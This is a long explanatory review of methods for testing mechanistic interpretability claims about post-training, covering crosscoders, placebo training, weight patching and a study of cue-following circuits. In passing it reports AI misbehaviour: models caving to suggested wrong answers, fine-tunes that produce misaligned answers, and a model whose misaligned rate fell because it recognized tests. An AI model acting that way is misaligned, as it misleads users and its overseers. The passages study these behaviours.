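An L1 crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version produced 3,176 chat-only latents. Most failed the test of whether they were specific to the chat model, which required a ratio below 0.2 for the part of the activation the crosscoder missed and below 0.5 for the part it reconstructed. Many had ratios for the reconstructed part as high as those of latents classed as shared by both models.

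#### The BatchTopK remedy

The remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text, a fixed number on average per token. Training then no longer pushes a weak base direction to zero. The limit on active latents also discourages splitting a concept, because two latents take up two places and one shared latent takes up one. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from a BatchTopK crosscoder. The BatchTopK set contained more genuinely chat-specific latents at every threshold they tried.

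They also tested whether the latents affected the model's output. They added the chat-side contributions of selected latents to the base model's state, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how far the output was from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ reduced this distance by 50%, and the half with the lowest reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a high Δ reduced it no more than those with a low Δ. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead worked almost as well as BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder had found useful latents that ranking by Δ did not identify.

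Over full replies, the part of the chat model's state that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the latents did. A more serious problem for claims about training is that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires on different text, because the two models share one set of activation strengths. Even a latent that passes every test may therefore represent a concept the base model already had. For example, if the base model represents refusal when it reads about a declined invitation, and chat training makes the same direction fire on requests for weapons, the latent for those requests can look chat-only.

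### A null test with two identical models

A method designed to find small differences between models may also report differences that don't exist. The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues reserves 80% of its latents for differences and trains them to predict the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's. The researchers tested for false findings by applying it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They compared the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors for the two copies, on a scale where 0.5 means equal lengths. All the reserved latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out as some do after real fine-tuning.

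Comparing two identical copies of a model is a useful but easy test, because the copies don't differ at all on the same text. It rules out artifacts of the crosscoder's own training. It can't show how many latents would stand out after fine-tuning that changed many activations but was unrelated to the behaviour, which was the difficulty with the sleeper agents.

Kassem and colleagues tested whether the latents that stood out mattered by steering with the three highest-ranked ones for each model. Usually only the top one affected the behaviour, so standing out was not enough to show that a latent mattered. They also report a false positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder across ten fine-tuned models, against 40% to 60% for other crosscoders. But they counted a false positive whenever a method found no working latent, which is a miss. The figures therefore show that Delta-Crosscoder misses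 less often, but not that it reports fewer spurious latents.

Kassem and colleagues found that the main latent increased misaligned answers in models fine-tuned on harmful advice, and that adding the same direction to the base model made it misaligned too. They conclude that the capability was already there but normally inactive. At the least, the base model's later layers could already turn that direction into misaligned answers, so fine-tuning did not have to build that part of the mechanism.

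### Choosing a null for a claim about post-training

A random network is too weak a null for a claim about post-training. Adebayo's randomization tests and the salmon test both check whether a finding depends on anything the model learned. Nearly everything a language model has learned comes from pretraining, so a finding can pass these tests against any number of random networks and still have nothing to do with post-training.

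Suppose a team says that safety training created a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The direction is 94% accurate in the post-trained checkpoint and at most 71% accurate in 99 random networks, so p = 0.01. In the base checkpoint, a direction found the same way is 92% accurate. The p-value is correct, but it tests the effect of all the model's training together, while the team's claim concerns only the two-percentage-point increase from the base checkpoint.

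*The Dead Salmons* calls beating random networks a low bar and lists partially trained checkpoints among the possible nulls. For a claim about post-training, the base model is such a checkpoint. The table ranks these nulls by the strength of the claim each supports, from weakest to strongest.

| Comparison | Claim it tests | What could still explain the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | The finding depends on learned weights | Pretraining |
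| Same checkpoint measured twice | The method's result is larger than its own noise | A stable feature that training never touched |
| Base model | The finding appeared or grew during post-training | An accident of one training run |
| Another seed of the same post-training | The procedure produces the finding reliably | A side effect of any fine-tuning |
| Unrelated fine-tune | The finding is specific to this kind of training | Some other ingredient of the same training |

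Measuring the same checkpoint twice shows how large a difference can appear when the model hasn't changed. If the base model scores 91% on one half of the test prompts and 93% on the other, a rise from 92% to 94% after training is weak evidence that training changed the model.

Unlike in the other comparisons, the finding should appear again when the training is repeated with another seed. If the second run produces the same refusals without the direction, that direction isn't necessary for training to produce the behaviour. Both runs should start from the same base checkpoint, since separately pretrained models don't share coordinates.

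An unrelated fine-tune is the most informative null in the table and the one that researchers most often lack. It should match the real training in length, learning rate and prompt format. Format alone can matter a great deal. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the special tokens that mark where a user's or the model's turn begins and ends. Fine-tuning on unrelated conversations in the same format would show how many of those latents come from the format and how many from what the chat model learned to say. (Placebo training, which removes only the suspected ingredient, is a stricter version of the same control.)

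The same p-value formula can be applied to the change from the base model. If the direction's accuracy rises by 2 points after safety training, and by at least that much in three of 19 unrelated fine-tunes, p is (3 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.2. Few teams can afford 19 training runs on a large model, and with four the smallest possible p is also 0.2. Reporting the change in each run is then more informative than reporting a p-value. If four unrelated runs changed accuracy by −1, 0, 1 and 3 points, a rise of 2 points after safety training would be unremarkable, but a rise of 20 points would be hard to dismiss.

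## Showing that the training caused the internal change

A finding that appears after safety training but not after unrelated fine-tuning probably has something to do with the safety training. But a round of post-training combines many ingredients, including the examples, the labels, the prompt format and the sheer number of updates. To show that one ingredient caused an internal change, researchers need to know what the model would have been like without it:

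effect of the ingredient = m(model trained with it) − m(model trained without it),

where m is an internal measurement, such as the average activation of twelve neurons, and the two runs match in everything else.

A researcher can start two training runs from identical weights and change one ingredient in the second. The difficulties are the cost and the choice of what should replace the ingredient. When the customer-service company repeated its run without the preference pairs, it tested whether the preference stage mattered. Running that stage for just as long on pairs with uninformative labels would test whether the annotators' preferences mattered. The base checkpoint is a poor substitute for such a run because it also lacks everything else in the stage.

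### What a finished model can't show

Saphra (2023), in *Interpretability Creationism*, argues that researchers who study only the final model can't tell why a structure arose. Some structures may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because the model needed them only early in training. Others may be side effects that never had a use. Disabling a structure doesn't always show whether the model needs it, because doing so puts the model in an unfamiliar state, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

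Neurons that respond to a single output class, for example, once looked like a promising way to interpret networks. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers found these neurons harmed performance, and later found that they were left over from early training.

Saphra found that text classifiers fine-tuned with different random seeds fell into clusters that generalized differently. Here too, the final models weren't enough to tell whether some runs were stuck in the worse cluster or just slow to leave it. Intermediate checkpoints showed that runs near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it, although some other runs moved to the better one.

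Saphra accepts that studying a finished model is enough to support simple claims, such as the claim that a neuron fires on a certain property. Saphra also accepts that watching training doesn't replace experiments. Barez and colleagues report that most interpretability research still treats the trained model as static.

### Placebo training

Placebo training matches the real training in amount and format but leaves out the suspected cause of the change. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), which trains models on a teacher model's choices, matches its controls to the real run unusually closely. The controls use the same prompts, answer vocabulary, number of examples, data order, optimizer and update budget, and differ only in the labels. One control randomizes the choices. A stricter one keeps the same count of every chosen word and the same prompt difficulty,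 but disagrees with the teacher on half the prompts. If a neuron changed as much under this control as in the real run, the teacher's particular decisions would not explain the change.

For preference data, the simplest placebo swaps the preferred and rejected responses in each pair with a probability of one half. The DPO loss on one pair is

L = −log σ(βd),

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and d is how much more the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than its frozen copy does. At the start of training d is 0, and the slope of the loss is −β/2. Swapping the pair reverses the sign of d, so the slope becomes +β/2. Over many pairs the pushes cancel, although the model still trains on the same text for the same number of steps.

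Because its updates cancel out, the placebo run may change the weights much less than the real run. Researchers should therefore report the size of the weight change in both runs. If the placebo run hardly changed the weights, we would expect the neurons to stay the same.

Swapping the labels in every pair teaches the opposite preference, so it doesn't work as a placebo. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) used labels that carried a hidden liking for an animal and compared the trained models with a control. With DPO, models trained on the normal labels won 80% of comparisons for cats and 96% for lions, while models trained on the reversed labels won 2% and 4%. Chance would be 50% if there were no ties, so the reversed labels may well have taught a dislike, though the study describes their results as near chance.

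Placebo runs can also separate two effects of the same training. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), researchers gave more weight to responses that people preferred. For each of four settings, they also trained ten controls that shuffled the weights among responses to the same prompt. The real weights increased the model's preference for the favoured responses more than any of the forty controls did. They also made the model worse at predicting human responses, but every control did so by at least as much. The first effect therefore depends on what people preferred, while uneven weights alone are enough for the second. (With ten controls, the smallest possible p-value in one setting is 1/11, or 0.09, so it matters that all four agree.)

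A comparison can also vary the training objective. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compares its method with DPO on preference pairs built from the same 251,334 annotations, so the two runs differ in what they optimize. It also runs its method on shuffled labels.

For a mechanistic claim, the researcher has to measure the internal change in every run. Suppose the twelve neurons' average activation falls by 2.6, 2.4 and 2.8 in three runs with real preferences, and by 2.1, 2.5 and 2.3 in three runs with random ones. The mean drops are 2.6 and 2.3, so the preferences account for about 0.3 of the drop, and even that is uncertain because the two groups overlap. The same design would suit the dispute over DPO and toxicity. If randomly swapped pairs reduced the toxic neurons' activation as much as the real pairs did, the preference for non-toxic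 text would not be the cause of the reduction.

### Intermediate checkpoints and repeated runs

Three of the ten requirements that Ciaperoni and colleagues set for comparative explanations concern this kind of evidence:

- **Specificity:** placebo controls should separate the effect of the intervention from the drift that any training causes.
- **Robustness:** the explanation should survive paraphrased prompts and a different selection of checkpoints.
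- **Onset localization:** intermediate checkpoints should show when the internal change first appears.

They suggest training the same simple probes on every layer of every saved checkpoint to map when and where the property becomes readable. Researchers would then patch activations in both directions between checkpoints from before and after the onset, and repeat the work with other seeds, paraphrases and placebo comparisons. Their medical-advice example compares only the models before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't locate an onset.

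Timing is better at ruling out an explanation than at confirming one. If a model's politeness rises at step 500 and the activity of certain neurons drops at step 2,000, the drop can't have caused the rise. If both happen at step 500, one may have caused the other, or a third change may have caused both.

*How a model got its weights* (Trott, 2026) describes a study that combined timing with interventions. The researchers looked for attention heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". In the smallest Pythia model, two heads in layer 3 began attending from "lamb" to words like "marinated" just as the model began to distinguish the meanings. They then disabled the heads they had identified at every checkpoint. This hurt performance more than disabling random heads, except early in training, when the model had not yet learned the skill.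 In larger models, losing a single head mattered less because other heads did similar work.

Trott also asks when such a finding carries over to another model. Across random seeds of the Pythia models, behaviour tends to develop through similar phases, and larger models converge earlier and more closely. But Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that the layers containing the most important heads for this task vary between seeds. A claim that models of this kind develop such heads at about the same point in training may therefore hold for a new seed even if a claim about a specific head, such as head 2 in layer 3, does not.

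A similar attention pattern doesn't guarantee a similar function. Heads in smaller models often failed when the wording varied, which suggests that they simply attend to the previous word. Heads in larger models did better.

These seeds vary pretraining. Two post-training runs from the same base checkpoint start with the same attention heads in the same positions, so a claim about a head identified by its number is more likely to hold in a second run.

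### Putting old weights back

Patched activations carry the effects of every earlier layer, so copying the value fetchers' outputs could not show that training had changed those heads. To test one component's own weights, a researcher can restore its base weights in the post-trained model (reversion) or give the base model only that component's trained weights (retention). *Weight Patching* (2026) does this for attention heads and single MLP neurons. The method doesn't assume that the two models differ only in the behaviour under study, so a component it finds may also have changed for other reasons.

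Testing in the two directions can give different results, as it can for activations. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (Liao, Bao and Cao, 2026) studied fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The updates to the attention layers' value and output weights alone recovered 43% to 87% of the gain in accuracy, yet reverting them left accuracy on charts unchanged. The MLP updates corrected many of the same errors, so either set of updates could partly replace the other.

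The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its importance. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a 64-layer coding model trained with reinforcement learning, one of which times out more often. The weight changes were spread widely, but swapping layers 24 to 31 transferred about half of the difference in timeouts, and swapping layers 16 to 47 transferred all of it. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that updates grew towards the last layers and concluded that those layers preferentially store what the model learned. Its layer swaps produced only marginal changes in performance, so they only weakly support that conclusion.

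Reversion shows which changed weights matter, but not which ingredient of the training changed them. For that, someone has to change the training.

### Changing the course of pretraining

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked whether induction heads, the heads that continue repeated text, produce most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in pretraining, and induction heads formed during the same period.

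This is only a correlation. As Olsson and colleagues point out, the model may at that moment learn to combine layers in general, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms together. They therefore changed the architecture. An induction head normally needs an earlier head to tell it which token came before each position. The modified models blended each position's key, the vector that attention heads search for, with the key before it:

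new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s between 0 and 1 for each head. One head can then do the job alone. One-layer models, which otherwise gained little in-context learning, now acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

This is much better evidence than the shared timing, since the researchers moved one event and the other moved with it. But the change helps any mechanism that uses the previous token, so it isn't specific to induction heads. Disabling heads in finished models supplied the more direct evidence, and Olsson and colleagues did that only in the smaller ones. They graded their evidence accordingly:

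| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also warned that the case is stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training. Later work by Biderman and colleagues supports this, citing evidence that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorized it in their weights.

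Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, intervened on the structure itself. In BERT, some attention heads come to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This structure appeared suddenly during pretraining, shortly before the model got better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To test whether the model needed it, they added a term to the training loss:

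L = L_prediction + λ · (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ discourages such attention, and a negative λ encourages it. Each setting had three training seeds. After 100,000 steps, ordinary models chose the grammatical sentence 74% of the time, compared with 67% for models with the structure suppressed. Encouraging the structure left accuracy at 74% and made the models worse at predicting words.

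Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for developing grammatical abilities, but the overall score doesn't support a claim that strong. Guessing gives 50%, so suppression removed 7 of the 24 points above chance, or 29%. The penalty may also have lowered the score by blocking useful attention unrelated to grammar. A matched penalty on unrelated pairs of words would serve as a placebo.

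Still, suppressing the heads during training can test whether the model needed them to learn, whereas disabling them in a finished model would test only whether it uses them now. The timing of the suppression also mattered. At 100,000 steps, a model whose suppression was lifted after 3,000 steps was slightly better than one trained normally, though the advantage faded with longer training. After long suppression, the structure never appeared suddenly, as it usually does.

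### Does post-training create cue-following?

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) combine many of these designs in *Many Biases, One Circuit* to study why language models abandon correct answers when a prompt contains a cue, such as "I think the answer is B". They conclude that pretraining builds the mechanism and post-training changes when and how strongly the model uses it. Many researchers instead attribute this behavior to alignment training, because human raters may reward agreement.

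The tests use multiple-choice questions and four kinds of cue. The user may suggest an answer, or the prompt may include an answer that the model supposedly gave before. The prompt may also mention something irrelevant about one of the incorrect options, or contain a sample question with the wrong answer marked as correct. A case counts as caving if the model answers correctly without the cue and picks the cued wrong option with it. In three post-trained models, resetting eight attention heads to their outputs without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of held-out cases. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%, so the effect is specific to a few heads. In a fourth model, Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was more spread out, and resetting eight heads reversed 44%.

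#### How the prompt format misled

Researchers usually test both the base and the post-trained model in chat format, with markers for the user's and the model's turns. The table compares this format with plain text. Each cell gives the caving rate before and after post-training, on questions that both models answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Chat format | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% → 62% | 70% → 62% |
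| Gemma-2-9B | 2% → 37% | 71% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% → 48% | 75% → 58% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19% → 77% | 33% → 43% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46% → 15% | 51% → 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 21% → 15% | 25% → 8% |

In chat format, post-training seems to create caving in the first four models. But their base versions answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, caving falls after post-training in three of the four, though the fall for Gemma-2-2B could be chance. Caving still rises in OLMo-2-7B, but the rise is significant only when the researchers score the probabilities of the answer letters (p = 0.04), not when they score the generated text (p = 0.21).

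The plain-text control supports the conclusion that base models already follow cues. A complete account should include both columns, because the released models normally run in chat format.

#### Copying the heads' weights

If post-training had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their base weights should reduce it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for six of the heads into the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu-3-8B. On a fixed set of questions, the model chose the cued answer 80% of the time before the change and 81% to 82% of the time after it.

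A null result like this could also mean the method can't detect anything, so as a positive control they copied weights that should have an effect. Copying the fine-tuned model's first two MLPs into the base model raised its rate from 21% to 57%, and copying its first twelve layers raised it to 90%. Copying weights can therefore change the behaviour. But this control copied far more weights, and in the opposite direction, so it doesn't show how small an effect the six-head test could detect.

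The result supports only the conclusion that the query and output weights of these heads don't account for the difference between the models. The heads still receive input from the post-trained layers before them, and training may have changed that input.

#### Training without cues

Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, the model now chose the cued answer 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the full fine-tuned model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 coding examples raised the rate to 81% to 91%. Resetting the eight heads undid 54% to 73% of the caving after the general examples and 37% to 58% after the coding ones, while resetting random heads undid at most 4%.

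This leaves out the suspected ingredient, training data that reward agreement. It shows that a model can start following cues in chat format without such data, but not that the data had no effect in the full training. The 200 examples also taught the model to answer questions in chat format, and cue-following may have developed with that ability. Without a cue, the base model got only 3% of these questions right in that format, while the tuned versions got about half right.

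A separate test changed the prompt but not the weights. Gupta and colleagues placed eight ordinary exchanges before the question. The base model caved on 19 of 41 matched items when the exchanges had chat roles, and on none when the same text lacked them. The roles therefore affect caving, at least with this content. They had not planned this matched comparison, however, and the 41 items come from only 11 distinct questions.

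#### The reinforcement learning stage

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 have public checkpoints from before and after their final reinforcement learning (RL) stage, which follows DPO. Gupta and colleagues compared these checkpoints in 13 tests across five model pairs and several question sets. The cue's effect on the probability of the wrong option grew in 12 of the tests, and 11 of those increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The increases were modest, ranging from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

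The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, where the effect changed by −0.1 points. Its RL stage changed the weights 45 times less than the 8-billion-parameter model's did, so this result is weak evidence about whether RL has the same effect on large models. Different post-training can also produce different susceptibility to cues. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, built from the same base as Tulu-3-8B, was about 15 points less susceptible than the final Tulu model.

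To find what mediates the rise, they took Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B and swapped attention patterns between each model's checkpoints from before and after RL. The swap covered six layers, which come immediately before the heads that attend to the cued letter. In those layers, each checkpoint used the patterns that the other had produced on the same prompt. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap transferred 72% or 73% of the difference between checkpoints in Tulu, depending on the direction, and 61% or 62% in OLMo. Answers to questions without cues stayed correct.

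The team had decided beforehand that these six layers must move more than twice as much as the strongest control set. Tulu failed this test because two random sets of layers that happened to include layer 17, which holds another important head of the circuit, moved 63% to 74%. A second round of controls excluded layer 17, the middle layers and the layers with the letter-reading heads. All 20 new random sets in each pipeline then moved less than 30% in both directions.

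The second round supports the claim that the effect runs through a particular region of the network. It can't restore support for the original claim about six layers, because the researchers chose the new exclusion after seeing the first results and reused the same questions. In Tulu, layer 17 alone moved 68% and 64% of the difference, and layer 17 and the six layers together moved 88% and 89%. Since the separate shares add up to far more than the joint share, layer 17 and the six layers probably lie largely on the same route.

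The swaps also don't show that RL changed the weights in those layers, since the change could have begun earlier. RL didn't act simply by making the letter-reading heads attend more to the cue. Scaling those heads' attention to match the other checkpoint moved 36% and 37% of the difference in OLMo, but none in Tulu.

Gupta and colleagues list 13 rules they had set in advance that their results did not meet. This is unusually candid, although the log of those rules has no outside timestamps. They also tested the circuit on open questions instead of multiple choice. Resetting the heads then reversed only 16% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, where the best random set of heads reversed 5%, so the heads may be partly a mechanism for choosing letters.

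The RL stage has one released run per model and no control run. The 13 tests show that cues had more effect after the stage, but not whether the rewards, the prompts or the extra updates were responsible. Repeating the stage from the same DPO checkpoint, with the same prompts but random rewards, would separate the effect of the rewards from that of the prompts and extra updates.

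## Criteria that a reviewer can check

Gupta and colleagues report that their cue-following results failed several rules they had set in advance. Reviewers have no agreed way to decide how much that should count against the study, which would have looked cleaner if it had set no rules. Several groups have proposed standards for mechanistic claims, but they disagree about whether to regulate the wording of a claim, the experiments behind it or what happens after publication. Other researchers care less about standards than about whether a tool solves a practical problem.

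### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a rule from econometrics. An economist who claims that a job-training scheme raised wages has to state the assumptions behind the claim, for instance that the people who joined were otherwise similar to those who didn't. Economists call an effect identified when the data and the assumptions together allow only one value for it.

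Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to state in a paper's abstract whether they make a causal claim and to name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, researchers should list their assumptions in a numbered section, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption did not hold. Papers that make no causal claim are exempt.

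They complain that researchers often offer a good score in place of these assumptions. If patching a head changes a model's answer, the score measures the effect of that intervention. To conclude that the head normally produces the answer, researchers also have to assume that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway and that their metric captures the behaviour they care about.

In the first of their two audits, one coder read the ten papers mentioned earlier. None had a section on assumptions, though six discussed assumptions in part. None tested an assumption directly, although three included some sensitivity analysis. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separately discussing the assumptions behind it.

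In the second audit, two coders independently reviewed 30 papers, and again neither found a dedicated section. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, so they would have found none even if all 30 papers had one. Lin and Liu defend this by saying that readers see the abstract first. That is a reason to audit abstracts, but the result is not evidence about what the full papers disclose.

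The two coders also often disagreed. On how far a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer for 57% of papers. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. The coders agreed on 17 of the 30 papers, and the statistic implies that they would have agreed on about 13 (42%) by chance. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers were counted as substituting a score for their assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

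Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, because papers with clear statements would be easy to code. But an unclear rubric would also produce low agreement, and if that is the cause, reviewers applying the rule would often disagree about whether a paper had complied.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence by the three levels of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at the next. The paper's example is refusal, including the case of a jailbroken model, one that someone has tricked into answering a request it should refuse.

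| Level | Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A layer's state predicts refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the state changes the refusal rate | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one jailbroken prompt, a different state would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

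A reviewer can apply this approach just by reading a paper. If its only evidence is a probe, a claim in the abstract that a layer "controls" refusal is too strong.

A researcher can run the same prompt through a language model again with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Joshi and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about language models when they consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

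The ladder puts patching a checkpoint and retraining it without the preference data on the same level because both are interventions, but they answer different questions. A study could have excellent interventional evidence that twelve neurons make a model polite and no evidence about which part of the training changed them. Joshi and colleagues also ask authors to specify the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, which separates the two claims. The estimand for the claim about the neurons is how much politeness the model loses when their earlier activity is restored, while the estimand for the claim about training is the difference in their activity between runs with and without the preference data.

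### Fixing predictions in advance

A correctly worded claim can still have passed its test by chance, especially if the researcher tried many hypotheses. If a researcher tests 15 false hypotheses and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a three-stage remedy called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

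1. **Predict:** derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it blind on new models.
2. **Intervene:** change the mechanism in different amounts, with controls for other explanations.
3. **Validate:** test whether the claim holds in a new setting without adjusting any parameter of the method.

Bugaud demonstrated this on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. On 300 new networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and the method found 92.0% of the true cases. Of the 15 hypotheses Bugaud considered, 13 failed to meet the preset thresholds. This is perhaps the best argument for the method, because without fixed thresholds some of those 13 might well have been reported as findings.

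Few groups can train 300 networks of the size that most post-training studies examine, but researchers can make predictions about models that already exist. For example, after the original toxicity study of GPT-2, someone could have predicted that the toxic neurons would account for at least half of DPO's effect in three newer models. Yang and colleagues later measured shares of 2.5% to 16%, which would have clearly refuted the prediction.

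### Grading claims in tiers

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of a website on evaluating mechanistic claims, grades the evidence for a claim in five tiers. Each tier requires everything in the tiers below it.

| Tier | Main evidence it adds | Example on the site |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined part, a measurement and a testable prediction | A dictionary feature that nobody has intervened on |
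| Causally suggestive | Disabling the part does more damage than disabling random parts of the same size | Most published circuits |
| Mechanistically supported | The part is enough on its own, and disabling it mainly affects this behaviour | The Greater-Than circuit |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree | Induction heads, as the strongest candidate |
| Validated within scope | The function of every component is known, and a new numerical prediction has come true | A toy transformer that does modular addition |

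Outside the tiers, a claim can also be judged "underdetermined", when several explanations fit equally well, or "disconfirmed". The site uses tiers because a score such as 0.73 would suggest more precision than the evidence has. Its most useful rule is that the weakest kind of evidence sets the tier, so even ten strong interventions can't make up for an unreliable measurement.

The placements are open to dispute. Shi and colleagues found that the Greater-Than circuit failed all three of their tests and that about half of its edges were unnecessary, which casts some doubt on its placement in the third tier.

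The order of the tiers is also a problem, because a claim can't leave the first tier, "proposed", until someone shows that the part is necessary. If either of two changes is enough to make a model refuse, neither is necessary, so a claim about one of them would stay at "proposed" even if inserting that change into the base model reproduced the refusals completely. And no tier requires a training control, so a claim could reach the top tier without any evidence about what training did.

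### Reviewing claims after publication

Lan and colleagues doubt that a verdict at publication is enough. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results incomparable. A checklist applied to either of the first two studies would probably have missed this.

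Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time, including results too small for a paper. Guidelines would develop from these discussions and stay open to revision. They want the guidelines to serve as "guides, not doctrines", because passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is.

The history of the field supports them. Many of the problems described in this reference, from saliency maps that didn't depend on the weights to crosscoder features that only looked new, came to light when other researchers re-examined a published method. But the platform depends on volunteers, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't have them yet. A committee deciding this week whether to approve a model update also needs a judgment on the evidence that exists now.

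Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, likewise prefer a cycle of questions to a static checklist. One of their questions is what a component does, as opposed to whether it matters. For example, when researchers briefly silenced a brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing immediately got worse, but after permanent damage to the region, it recovered. The sudden silencing had also disrupted regions downstream, so the first experiment alone would have been misleading about what the silenced region does.

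Hu and colleagues want researchers to state what operation a component performs, then predict which later quantities should change and which shouldn't. But a reviewer who asks only whether disabling the component hurts the behaviour would accept the silencing experiment.

### Judging a tool by its use

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from reverse-engineering whole models. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety and measures progress on a proxy task, a smaller test with a clear outcome. It tries the simplest method first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops something more complex only if that fails.

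Researchers can show that a model's alignment score is too good without identifying a complete circuit. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

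Even so, the 8% can only show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test if subtracting the direction removes that suspicion and leaves the model's other reasons for behaving well intact. To judge this mechanistic claim, a reader would want to know what happens when researchers subtract random directions of the same size.

#### A practical test of interpretability tools

Testing whether an explanation is useful can be as severe as applying a formal standard. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes CHIVE, a pipeline that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's transcripts and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because the names of two parameters were misleading. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and the pipeline can check this by sampling 30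 new responses.

The researchers then used thousands of these experiments to evaluate interpretability tools. An AI agent read a transcript and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations (a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into text). None of these agents predicted better than an agent that only read the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of agents.

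The tools' outputs usually included both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript. The outputs almost never included a claim that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such outputs, including the kind Anthropic publishes in its system cards, are only suggestive.

The paper discusses the test's limits. Most of the behaviours were simple, and anyone who can sample the model can answer the test questions by making the edit. The tools also only read activations, so the result is not evidence against patching.

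One of the same tools did better on a different task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with the tool outperformed the baselines when investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The findings are compatible because the agent in that audit had to discover what was wrong, whereas in CHIVE it already had a behaviour and a proposed cause. A tool may help an agent find a possible cause but still be poor at establishing whether it is the actual cause.

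#### Why pragmatists still need causal claims

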